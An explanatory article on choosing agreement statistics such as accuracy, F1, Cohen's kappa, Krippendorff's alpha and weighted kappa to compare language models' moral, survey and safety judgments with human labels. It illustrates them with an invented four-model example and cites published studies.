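# Choosing agreement statistics for measuring how well a model matches human values

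## The data and the four kinds of statistic

Value alignment is the fit between how an AI system behaves and what people value. Researchers usually measure it in large language models by putting the same questions to a model and a group of people, then reducing the match between their answers to one number. They can use several statistics to calculate that number, and a model that ranks first on one may rank last on another.

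In *Measuring Human-AI Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Norhashim and Hahn (2024) made an early attempt at this kind of measurement. They took short stories from a crowdsourced collection, each with a moral and an immoral way for the character to act, and gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each prompt many times because its answers varied. Their score reflected how consistently the model answered as well as which action it favored, because they argued that a model that sides with a value only half the time is hardly aligned with it.

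### Where people and models label the same things

Moral-judgment benchmarks are the most direct setting. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and here a typical question describes something a person does and asks for a verdict. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 short scenarios from an existing collection called ETHICS, 100 for each of five kinds of moral judgment. Three people from a pool of five labelled each scenario, and seven language models judged the same scenarios with the same options. For everyday morality, the options were "morally wrong" and "not morally wrong". Three people are enough to give a majority verdict but too few to show how divided a larger public would be. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses dilemmas with many human verdicts each and gives the model each dilemma once per verdict, so a dilemma that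 fifty people judged goes to the model fifty times.

Opinion surveys supply much larger human samples. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) asked four models 143 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. He compared their answers with those of national samples, including 2,596 people in the United States and 1,200 in Czechia. Most of the questions take a number as their answer, often from 1 to 10, and researchers can compare a model's answers with either the national average or the share of people who chose each number. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) points out that opinion questions have no correct answer, so researchers have to compare the model's answers as a whole with those of a particular group.

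In safety research, the model being compared with people is often an LLM judge, a language model that labels other models' outputs in place of human annotators. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for behaviour such as flattering users, claiming human feelings or encouraging dependence, with 3,147 checks per model. That is far more reading than a few annotators could do, so Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, judged whether each reply broke the relevant rule. Six people also labelled 90 of the replies as a check on the judge. The agreement statistic applies only to the judge, not to the models that wrote the replies.

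Safety labels are usually just "safe" or "unsafe". *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such labels. The judges tested did better on openly harmful content, such as violence, than on bad advice in regulated fields, such as finance. A single overall figure for a judge can average over both kinds of content.

### Items, raters and the two-by-two table

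An *item* is one question, scenario or model output that both people and the model label. A *rater* is a person or model that labels items. Most studies combine the human labels on each item into a *majority label*, the label most human raters gave, and compare the model's label with it.

Merging the labels into one is a convenience. Machidon and colleagues call their majority label a "pragmatic comparison point" and say that it is not moral truth. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that more than one label may be right if an item's wording is ambiguous or people disagree about it on principle, and that a single merged label hides this. An item is *contested* when a substantial minority of people reject its majority label.

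When two raters choose between two labels, a *two-by-two table* contains all the information about how well their ratings match. The table below comes from *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which used Claude Sonnet 3.5 as a safety judge and had a human annotator check 855 of its verdicts on responses from AI agents working without stored memory.

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
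| Human: unsafe | 79 | 4 | 83 |
| Human: safe | 35 | 737 | 772 |
| Total | 114 | 741 | 855 |

The two raters agree in the top-left and bottom-right cells and disagree in the other two. The totals along the edges are the *marginals*, the number of times each rater used each label. The human said "unsafe" 83 times and the judge 114 times, so the judge was stricter. You can't tell from the marginals whether raters agree on individual items, because two raters could each say "unsafe" 83 times and never about the same response. Safety data also tend to be lopsided. Here the *prevalence* of "unsafe", the share of items that carry the label, is only about one in ten by the human's count.

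Labels are either *nominal* or *ordered*. Nominal labels are names without an order, such as "disrespect" and "broken promise" as reasons why an act is wrong. Ordered labels lie along a scale, as the World Values Survey's numbers do. The difference matters because only ordered labels allow near misses. If most people answer 8, a model that answers 7 has done better than one that answers 1.

Some label sets are hard to classify. *SimBench* (2025) draws on safety data in which people read 990 conversations with a chatbot and answered yes, no or unsure when asked whether its last reply was unsafe. "Unsure" might be a halfway point between yes and no, or it might equally mean that the rater could not follow the conversation. An analyst has to decide how to interpret it before choosing a statistic, because the data don't show which meaning is right.

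### Three questions behind one number

"Does the model agree with people?" is too loose to have an answer. At least three sharper questions hide inside it.

The *majority question* is whether the model gives the answer that most people gave. It makes sense when a study needs one target per item, for instance to decide whether a reply should reach the user.

A harder question is whether the model could join the panel as one more rater without lowering the panel's quality. This differs from the majority question because people do not always match the majority either. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) starts from the point that nobody can tell whether a model's score against the majority label is good without knowing what a person would score. The test draws several human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the model's label, and checks whether agreement within the panel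 falls by more than a small margin.

In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge's verdict matched an individual annotator's in 86.7% of comparisons. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with one another. Two people labelling the same reply matched in 88.9% of comparisons, so the judge came close to the human level. Both figures come from only 90 replies, so the small gap between them is weak evidence of a real difference.

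A model can also agree with human experts more than they typically agree with each other. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) added each of 54 models to a panel of three experts who were scoring answers for correctness, and found four models that did this, which they classed as "super-consistent". They leave open whether such a model is more reliable than a person or has flattened judgments that ought to vary. More agreement is always better on the majority question, but it may not be on the one-more-rater question.

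The *spread question* is whether the model reproduces the way people divide. Answering it requires the *answer distribution*, the share of people, or of repeated model answers, for each option of an item. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6-sol 256 American personas, short profiles of invented people, and had the model answer survey questions as each of them. On abortion, 97% of the personas took the position that 61% of real respondents held. The model matched the majority position but left out almost all of the large minority on the other side.

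*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares how 25 models and people choose to act in different situations. Where people were about evenly divided, a model's repeated answers still agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average.

The majority and spread questions can reward opposite behaviour. Suppose people split 61 to 39 on an item. A model that always gives the majority answer is flawless on the majority question but badly wrong about the spread. If it instead varies its answers in the proportion 61 to 39, it matches the spread exactly but gives the minority answer about four times in ten. For that reason, *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) treats picking the panel's preferred answer and estimating how much the panel disagrees as separate abilities. Which of them a study should test depends on what the labels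 are for. Omar and colleagues distinguish work that needs the signal people share from work that studies the disagreement itself.

### Four families of statistic

*Exact match*, the simplest kind of statistic, measures accuracy, which is the share of items on which the model's label equals the majority label. Almost anyone can understand it, but raters can match without exercising any judgment. Two raters who each label nine items in ten "safe" will agree on most items even if neither reads them. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) keeps raw agreement as a useful baseline but warns that it overstates reliability when one label dominates.

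*Chance-corrected agreement* discounts that kind of coincidence. The best-known statistics of this kind are Cohen's kappa, for two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha, for any number of raters, even if some didn't label every item. Both compare the raters' actual agreement with the agreement expected from how often they use each label. These statistics suit the one-more-rater question because an analyst can compute them both between two people and between a person and a model, then compare the results. An analyst can also compute them against the majority label, as a stricter way of answering the majority question.

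*Association* statistics, such as Cramér's V for nominal labels and correlation for numbers, measure how much one set of labels helps to predict another, regardless of whether the labels match. They are suitable when matching would mean nothing, as with a taste for pop and a taste for opera. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) uses Cramér's V to measure how closely a taste for one kind of music goes with a taste for another, among survey respondents and in answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

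Association between a model's ratings and people's does not directly answer any of the three questions. A judge that grades every essay too harshly by the same amount can still rank them exactly as people do. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports correlation, the size of the judge's errors, and kappa for pass/fail decisions, because a high correlation does not guarantee that the judge and the examiner pass the same students.

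*Distributional distance* serves the spread question by measuring how far the model's answer distribution is from the human one on each item. Which distance to use depends on whether the answer options have an order. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, uses the Jensen-Shannon distance for unordered options and the Wasserstein distance for ordered ones. If people mostly said "strongly agree", the Wasserstein distance places a model that mostly answers "agree" closer to them than one that mostly answers "strongly disagree", while the Jensen-Shannon distance treats the two models as equally far off. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) computes both distances on the same survey questions, along with an equal blend of the two. Among the published survey studies that Libovický lists, some use accuracy, one uses correlation and several use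 distances between distributions, but none uses a chance-corrected measure.

### One hundred scenarios and four models

One small invented data set illustrates the statistics. Ten people each label the same 100 scenarios as "wrong" or "not wrong". They all agree on 70 scenarios and split 6 to 4 on the other 30, which are the contested items. The majority says "wrong" on 20 scenarios and "not wrong" on 80.

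Four models, A to D, then give each scenario one label. The table shows how many scenarios of each kind a model calls "wrong".

| Human votes for "wrong" | Scenarios | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 of 10 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 of 10 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 20 | 16 |
| 0 of 10 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 0 | 28 | 44 | 78 |

The ten people cast 1,000 votes, 240 of them for "wrong". Reducing each scenario to its majority label discards 120 dissenting votes, four on each contested scenario. The majority labels are enough to fill a two-by-two table for each model, written here as one row.

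| Model | Majority "wrong", model "wrong" | Majority "wrong", model "not wrong" | Majority "not wrong", model "wrong" | Majority "not wrong", model "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 16 | 4 | 12 | 68 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 24 | 56 |
| D | 2 | 18 | 76 | 4 |

Model A labels none of the 100 scenarios as wrong, including the 20 wrong ones. A one-line program could produce the same labels without using the text.

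B flags 16 of the 20 items that the majority flagged and 12 of the 80 that the majority did not. It therefore disagrees with the majority on 16 items, all of them contested, and on each one four of the ten people agree with B.

C is strict. It flags all 20 wrong scenarios, but it also flags 24 of the other 80, made up of the 20 contested ones and 4 in which all ten people saw nothing wrong. Someone who worries more about missed wrongs than about false accusations would prefer C to B.

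D reverses nearly all of the majority's labels. It flags 2 of the 20 scenarios the majority calls wrong and 76 of the 80 others. It matches the majority on only six scenarios, all of them contested, and gives the opposite answer on each of the 70 scenarios where the ten people are unanimous.

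## Scoring a model against the majority label

The most direct way to rank models A to D is by accuracy, the share of items on which each model gives the majority label. Calculating accuracy requires exactly one human label and one model label per item. People disagree and models vary their answers, so researchers have to make several choices before they can calculate it.

### From many answers to two labels

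People should label the items without seeing the model's labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that on one label, the F1 score of OpenAI's GPT-4 rose from 0.28 to 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it was scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The score rose because people had moved towards the model's answers, not because the model had improved.

The next step is to merge the human labels. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a benchmark of harmful election posts, gives the usual argument for a majority vote, which is that individual errors cancel out and the error rate falls exponentially as researchers add raters. If three independent raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time, and with five raters it is right about 94% of the time. This reasoning assumes that every item has a right answer and that raters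 usually find it. When people disagree on principle, adding raters only gives a better estimate of which side is larger.

An item may have no majority label when the number of raters is even, someone abstains or there are more than two labels. Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026), in *Jawboning the Fed*, used language models to sort news about politicians' remarks on the US central bank into calls for looser policy, calls for tighter policy and neither. Three people labelled 250 of the items as a check. All three disagreed on ten items, which the researchers dropped because they saw no principled way to break the tie. Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025), in *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, asked four medical experts which of two summaries was better and allowed "tie" as an answer, so they could count a two-two split as a tie.

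A model's score can change a lot depending on whether ties are counted. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early test of LLM judges, GPT-4 agreed with human judges 85% of the time with ties left out and 66% with ties counted. Agreement between people also fell, from 81% to 63%, so GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with each other under both methods.

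Researchers also need to reduce the model's answers to a single label. They can ask once with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero, or ask several times and take the most common answer. Baretti and colleagues asked three models once each and took the majority answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that a majority vote across models agreed with individual people more closely than a single model did, with Krippendorff's alpha higher by 0.07 on average. A score for a panel of models is therefore not comparable with a score for one model.

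*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) is a recent example of this procedure. Three people and an LLM judge decided whether each of 299 chatbot replies agreed with the user inappropriately. The people worked alone, discussed their disagreements, and then settled their own labels without seeing the judge's. One person abstained on each of two items, but the other two agreed on both. The judge matched the majority on 275 items, an accuracy of 92% (95% confidence interval: 88% to 95%). All 24 of its errors were false alarms, so it caught all 131 replies that the majority had flagged. A judge that missed 24 of those replies and raised no false alarms would have the same accuracy.

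### When accuracy is the right choice

Accuracy is easy to understand, works with any number of labels and needs only one human label per item, which helps to explain its popularity. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies and lists accuracy and raw agreement among the most commonly reported measures.

Scoring against the majority label is the right choice when the answer is settled, the system has to make one decision per item, and the two kinds of error are about equally bad. Suppose a filter checks whether a reply contains someone's home address. A rater who disagrees with the others has probably misread the reply, and the filter must either block it or let it through. Moral verdicts fit these conditions less well, as the four invented models show.

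| Model | Matches on "wrong" (of 20) | Matches on "not wrong" (of 80) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 80 | 0.80 |
| B | 16 | 68 | 0.84 |
| C | 20 | 56 | 0.76 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 0.06 |

Model A never labels a scenario "wrong", yet its accuracy is higher than that of C, which identifies every wrong act. Only 20 scenarios have the majority label "wrong", so A makes 20 errors by missing them all, while C makes 24 by labeling other acts "wrong". Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two labels, would rank C above A.

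### What people score on the same scale

B's 0.84 is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. A randomly chosen member of the ten-person panel matches the majority on all 70 unanimous scenarios and, on average, on 18 of the 30 contested ones, which split 6 to 4. That is 88% of all scenarios. Two members match each other less often, on about 14 of the contested scenarios and 84% overall, because only 21 of the 45 possible pairs agree on a 6 to 4 split.

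B's accuracy equals that 84%, but this doesn't show that B agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. B's accuracy measures agreement with the majority, and the human figure for that is 88%. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports all three figures for a task in which people and an LLM judge chose the more persuasive of two arguments. The judge matched the human majority 72% of the time, 16 points more often than two people matched each other (56%). But people sided with the majority 65% of the time, so the judge's lead on the same measure was 7 points.

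Even this comparison favours people a little, because each person's own vote helps to make the majority. In a panel of three, one vote often decides the majority. The remedy is to leave one person out, take the majority of the rest, and score both that person and the model against it. When Chen and colleagues did this with each of their four experts in turn, the expert left out matched the majority of the others 45% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 47% of the time. In the ten-person example the correction changes nothing, because removing one voter never overturns a 6 to 4 split.

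A model that always gives the majority label has an accuracy of 1.00. It matches a randomly chosen person on 88% of scenarios, while two randomly chosen people match each other on 84%.

On any item, the majority label by definition matches the most people, so a model that always gives it gets the highest score that one label per item allows. People score lower because some of them hold minority views, which are not mistakes on a contested question. The model's higher score is therefore not superhuman alignment. The 88% average also doesn't show whose views the model fails to match. If the same four people dissent on every contested scenario, the model agrees with them on 70% of scenarios and with the other six people on 100%.

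A real model has come close to this position. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 555 Americans to rate from 0 to 9 how appropriate various acts are in various places, such as laughing at a job interview. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came closer to the average rating than any participant did. However, the researchers asked the model to predict the average, while they asked participants for their own ratings. They defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is a person's estimate of a shared norm, which is plausible for ratings of manners but much less so for views on abortion.

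The models also tended to err in the same direction. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7, while people's average rating was 6.4, perhaps because it did not account for hymns and scripture. A widely used model would repeat its odd ratings wherever people relied on it, whereas one person's odd ratings have little effect on an average.

### How the reference moves the score

The majority label is only one possible reference, and Li and colleagues warn that raw agreement depends on which reference a study uses. They cite the GPT-4 judge that Chen and colleagues tested, which agreed with at least one of the four experts on 83% of the summary pairs but with the expert majority on only 51%.

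The 83% is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that picked at random would still match at least one expert on about 60% of the pairs. All four experts agreed on just 19% of the pairs, and on the rest they chose at least two of the three possible answers. Adding experts would raise the 60%, since at least one member of a large enough panel would choose almost any answer. The 51% looks low partly because the experts themselves rarely agreed. With one expert left out at a time, GPT-4 did about as well as they did.

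Researchers can also raise the score by choosing which items to keep. Baretti and colleagues found that their models' majority label matched the human one on 79% of the 240 items that had a human majority. They note that keeping only items on which at least two people agree selects the easier cases, "mechanically inflating accuracy". Counting the ten dropped items as misses would lower the figure only to 76%. The score fell further when they compared each person with each model instead of comparing majority labels. Agreement then ranged from 63% to 75%, close to the 67% to 68% between people. This suggests that a single model was about as close to a person as another person was, which is a sounder claim than the 79% on its own.

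The invented data show that the reference can change the ranking as well as the score.

| Model | Majority label, all items | One person at random | At least one of the ten | Unanimous items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

A scores higher than C only against the majority label on all items. Four people in ten agree with C on 20 scenarios that it calls wrong. C gets no credit for these scenarios under the majority label, but gets four tenths of a match on each when compared with individuals. B gets a perfect score in the last two columns because it disagrees with the majority only on contested scenarios. Even D agrees with at least one person on the 30 contested scenarios.

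*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compares models mainly with individual people, so that it treats people and models alike. Scoring the same model outputs on the same texts against the majority label instead raised Krippendorff's alpha by 0.08. If the claim is that a model could stand in for a person, individual people are the fairer reference.

### Cutting graded answers in two

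Accuracy requires labels that either match or don't, so researchers with graded answers sometimes split the scale into "agree" and "disagree". In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) asked 112 people and five models how far an AI assistant should uphold each of 56 values, such as honesty or national security. The questions covered four settings in seven countries, and answers ranged from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). The researchers averaged the human and model answers separately, rescaled the averages to a 0–1 range, and converted each to "agree" or "disagree". Their "alignment rate" is the F1 score between the human and model labels.

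F1 measures agreement on one chosen label:

F1 = 2 × items on which both sides use the label ÷ (times the model uses it + times people use it)

Shen and colleagues preferred F1 to accuracy because "agree" and "disagree" were not equally common. F1 on the label "wrong" doesn't reward a model like A for never using that label. A scores 0, and C scores 2 × 20 ÷ (44 + 20), or 0.63. But the ranking depends on the label chosen, and on "not wrong" A leads again, by 0.89 to 0.82. F1 also leaves out every item on which neither side uses the label. The best average in *ValueCompass*, 0.529 for a version of DeepSeek-R1, therefore does not mean that the model and people agreed on 53% of the values.

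The cut also discards how far apart the model and people are. Suppose it falls at the midpoint and people average 0.52 on some value. A model at 0.48 counts as disagreeing with them, while a model at 1.00 counts as agreeing. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this "information loss" and propose "alignment distance", the absolute difference between the model's average and people's average before the cut. The distance is 0.04 for the first model and 0.48 for the second, which correctly ranks the first as closer to people.

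Some of DeepSeek-R1's low alignment rate for India may come from small differences that straddle the cut. The rate was 0.255 for India and 0.685 for Germany. In the two settings where the researchers compare these countries value by value, distances were mostly below 0.1 for Germany and often above it for India. A distance of 0.1 is less than half a step on the original five-point scale.

Adding the distance does not recover all the lost information, because it is calculated after the responses are averaged. Each combination of country and setting had only four respondents, and two who strongly agree and two who strongly disagree produce the same average as four who are neutral. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, used the same rate to compare the values that models state with the actions they choose. They acknowledged the same loss and added the same distance.

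Requiring an exact match on the full scale causes the opposite problem, because every near miss counts as a failure. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), an LLM judge and two people rated 100 responses from 1 to 5 by how strongly they endorsed limits on rights. The judge exactly matched one person on 80% of responses and the other on 62%, and the two people matched each other on 56%. When ratings one point apart also counted as matches, all three figures were between 95% and 98%. But this looser count is easy to satisfy, since a judge that always answered 3 would be within one point of every rating except 1 and 5.

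## Correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha remove the credit that model A gets for labelling every scenario "not wrong". On both scales, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement two raters would have if their labels were unrelated to the items.

### Kappa on model B

Kappa uses two quantities from the two-by-two table. The first, observed agreement (Po), is the share of items on which the raters match. When the majority label serves as one of the raters, Po equals accuracy, so B's Po is 0.84.

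The expected agreement, Pe, comes from the marginals. The majority label is "wrong" for 20% of the scenarios, and B labels 28% of them "wrong". If the two sets of labels were unrelated, both would be "wrong" for 0.20 × 0.28 = 5.6% of scenarios and both "not wrong" for 0.80 × 0.72 = 57.6%. Pe is the sum, 0.632.

B therefore had 1 − 0.632 = 0.368 left to gain above chance, and it gained 0.84 − 0.632 = 0.208. Kappa is the share of the available gain that B achieved:

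kappa = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe) = 0.208 ÷ 0.368 = 0.57

| Model | Po | Pe | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.632 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.76 | 0.536 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.332 | −0.41 |

C now ranks above A, which had the highest accuracy. A scores exactly 0, as does any rater that uses only one label when the other rater uses both. D scores below 0 because it matches the majority less often than unrelated labels would.

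The marginals also limit how high or low kappa can go. *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024) describes Cohen's method for finding the highest possible agreement, which adds up the smaller of the two raters' rates for each label. For C this gives 0.20 + 0.56 = 0.76, exactly the agreement that C reached. A model that uses the label "wrong" 44 times when the majority uses it 20 times cannot get a kappa above 0.48, so C's whole shortfall comes from its strictness. B's maximum kappa is 0.78, well above its score. D's kappa of −0.41 is close to −0.47, the lowest possible value at its rates.

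With more than two labels, Pe is the sum of one product per label, and the rest of the formula stays the same. Warrens (2014), in *New Interpretations of Cohen's Kappa*, shows that this kappa is a weighted average of separate kappas, one for each label against all the others. A middling kappa can therefore come from good agreement on "broken promise" and poor agreement on "disrespect".

### Alpha on the same labels

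Alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do ÷ De

Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) calculates both from a coincidence table, which counts labels instead of items. Each scenario goes into the table twice, once with the majority label first and once with the model's label first. For B, the 16 matches on "wrong" become 32 entries, the 68 matches on "not wrong" become 136, and each of the 16 disagreements adds one entry to each of the two cells for mismatched labels.

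| | Wrong | Not wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| Not wrong | 16 | 136 | 152 |
| Total | 48 | 152 | 200 |

The observed disagreement, Do, is the share of entries in the two mismatching cells, 32 ÷ 200 = 0.16. The expected disagreement, De, is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the 200 without replacement will differ, which is 2 × 48 × 152 ÷ (200 × 199) = 0.367. Alpha is 1 − 0.16 ÷ 0.367 = 0.56.

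The same steps give −0.11 for A, 0.45 for C and −0.87 for D. The values for B and C are close to their kappas, but those for A and D are not.

A's two scores differ because kappa and alpha use different rates to estimate chance agreement. Kappa's Pe uses A's own rate for "wrong", which is zero. A rater with that rate would match this majority on 80% of scenarios whatever they contained. A matches it on 80%, so its kappa is zero. Alpha pools the 200 labels, 10% of which are "wrong", and applies that rate to both raters. Two unrelated raters with that rate would disagree on about 18% of scenarios. A disagrees with the majority on 20%, so its alpha is below zero. In effect, alpha lowers A's score for using "wrong" at a different rate from people.

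Alpha can also be calculated when some labels are missing, which is common when different people label different items. An item with m labels contains m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair has a weight of 1 ÷ (m − 1), so every label counts equally however many people labelled the item. An item with only one label is excluded because there is nothing to compare it with. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four observers labelled 12 items, leaving 7 of the 48 cells empty. One of the 41 labels was the only one for its item, so the calculation used the other 40.

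### Scott's pi and a common mistake

Scott's pi (1955) links kappa and alpha. It uses kappa's formula but calculates Pe from the pooled labels. Of the pooled labels from B and the majority, 24% are "wrong", so Pe is 0.24² + 0.76² = 0.635 and pi is 0.56.

Kappa is never below pi. If the two raters use a label at rates p and q, that label adds pq to kappa's Pe and ((p + q) ÷ 2)² to pi's. The second term exceeds the first by ((p − q) ÷ 2)², which cannot be negative, so pi's Pe is at least as large as kappa's. Both statistics equal 1 − (1 − Po) ÷ (1 − Pe), which falls as Pe rises unless agreement is perfect. Kappa and pi are therefore equal only when the raters use every label at the same rate.

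Alpha differs from pi only in how it draws the two labels. Pi's calculation puts the first label back before drawing the second, so a label can be compared with itself, and alpha's does not. Let n be the total number of labels and n_k the number of labels of kind k. Then

De = 1 − Σ n_k(n_k − 1) ÷ (n(n − 1)) = (n ÷ (n − 1)) × (1 − Σ (n_k ÷ n)²)

The last bracket is 1 − Pe as pi defines it. Substituting De into the formula for alpha gives

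alpha = 1 − ((n − 1) ÷ n) × (1 − pi) = pi + (1 − pi) ÷ n

For B, with 200 labels, the extra term is 0.002. This is consistent with *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), which describes two-rater nominal alpha as "asymptotically equal" to Scott's pi.

When two raters give nominal labels to every item, the formulas for alpha and Scott's pi are equivalent, apart from the small term in n. James's guide mistakenly states that alpha is mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa in this case. Model A is a counterexample, with a kappa of 0 and an alpha of −0.11.

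A small data set can make alpha look equivalent to kappa. In Krippendorff's simplest example, two observers label ten items, giving an alpha of 0.095, a kappa of 0.091 and a pi of 0.048. Alpha is close to kappa here only because, with 20 labels, the term that alpha adds to pi is about as large as the gap between pi and kappa.

The difference between kappa and alpha is often negligible in real data. For the safety judge in *Remembering More, Risking More*, both come to 0.78, even though the judge was stricter than the human checker. The difference matters when a model is much stricter or much more lenient than people.

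The formulas can also be used to check published figures, because alpha can exceed kappa by at most (1 − kappa) ÷ n. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*, Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) had people and models rate how well the parts of each of 70 summaries fitted together, on a three-point scale. They report a kappa of 0.35 and a nominal alpha of 0.41 for Amazon's Titan Express, but with 70 or more complete pairs of ratings, alpha cannot be even 0.01 higher than kappa. For Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5, they report a kappa of 0.44 and an alpha of 0.35. Swapping the two alphas would make both rows possible, so the table probably has them the wrong way round.

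### Whether strictness should lower the score

Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa because it calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. They argue that this lowers the score when raters use labels at similar rates and lets systematic disagreement raise it.

For example, two pairs of raters might each label 100 items, with each pair agreeing on 60. In the first pair, each rater labels 50 items "wrong", and their 40 disagreements split equally in both directions. In the second, a person labels 70 items "wrong" and a model labels 30 "wrong", and every disagreement is an item that only the person labels "wrong". Pi is 0.20 for both pairs, but kappa is 0.20 for the first pair and 0.31 for the second.

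*Judging the Judges* (2024) prefers Scott's pi for LLM judges for much the same reason, since kappa adjusts for a difference between raters that the study is meant to measure. Such differences are common. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models rate social media comments for hate speech and found that the models differed systematically from people in severity.

There is also a case for kappa, because people and models have different labeling habits, and separate marginals describe them more accurately than a shared rate does. Kappa's score of 0 for model A is arguably fairer than a negative score, since A's labels contain no information about the scenarios but do not contradict the majority's either. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey, mentions a proposal to report both kinds of figure, because the choice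 between them can determine whether a result meets an accepted cutoff.

Alpha or pi is the better choice when a study tests whether a model could take a person's place, because it matters if the model labels things "wrong" more or less often than people do. Kappa is easier to defend when the analyst can adjust the model's strictness later, for instance by moving the cutoff on a harm score, and first wants to know whether the model's labels follow people's at all.

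### Ordered answers

Plain kappa treats every mismatch as equally bad. Weighted kappa replaces the count of mismatches with an average distance:

weighted kappa = 1 − average observed distance ÷ average expected distance

Linear weights define the distance between the two answers as the number of steps separating them, and quadratic weights square that number. An answer four steps away therefore counts as much as four one-step misses under linear weights and sixteen under quadratic weights.

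Suppose people's answers to 100 questions are spread evenly over a five-point scale. Model X matches people on 60 questions and is one step away on the other 40. Model Y matches them on 94 questions, but on the other six it answers "strongly agree" where people strongly disagree, or the reverse. Both models use each point on the scale as often as people do. If a model's answers were unrelated to people's, they would be 1.6 steps apart on average, and the average squared distance would be 4.

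| Model | Unweighted kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Y | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Y leads under linear weights because its six errors total 24 steps and X's total 40. Under quadratic weights, X leads because Y's errors total 96 and X's still total 40. Quadratic weights suit a study in which reversing someone's position is far worse than understating it. Researchers should choose the weights before they see the scores, because the choice can determine which model scores higher.

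Alpha handles ordered labels through its distance function. The interval version squares the numerical difference between two labels, as quadratic weights do. The ordinal version uses the number of labels that fall between two ranks, so a step across a heavily used part of the scale counts as a larger disagreement. For one table of labels, Krippendorff gets 0.743 for nominal alpha, 0.815 for ordinal and 0.849 for interval.

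The gap between nominal and ordinal alpha can be larger. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people used a four-point scale to rate how likely each newspaper article made a political challenger's victory seem. Nominal alpha was 0.48 and ordinal alpha was 0.76, because most disagreements were only one rank apart. Bedemariam and colleagues compared people with Claude 2.1 and report a nominal alpha of 0.42 and an ordinal alpha of 0.60. Readers can't interpret an alpha for ordered answers unless the study names the distance function.

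A high alpha also does not show that the answers form an ordered scale. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, the nine models had an alpha of 0.758 with one another on a question about violence, but the fitted thresholds between the five answers were out of order. This suggests that the models were not using the answers as steps from less to more.

### Why a joint alpha hides the model

Researchers with more than two raters often use Fleiss' kappa. Artstein and Poesio point out that, despite its name, it extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, because it estimates chance agreement from the pooled labels of all raters. On complete nominal data, Krippendorff's alpha equals Fleiss' kappa plus (1 − kappa)/n, where kappa is Fleiss' kappa and n is the total number of labels.

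Because both statistics accept any number of raters, a researcher can add the model to the human panel and report one joint figure. That figure mostly reflects how well the people agree with each other, not how well the model agrees with them. With ten people and one model, for example, only 10 of the 55 pairs of raters include the model.

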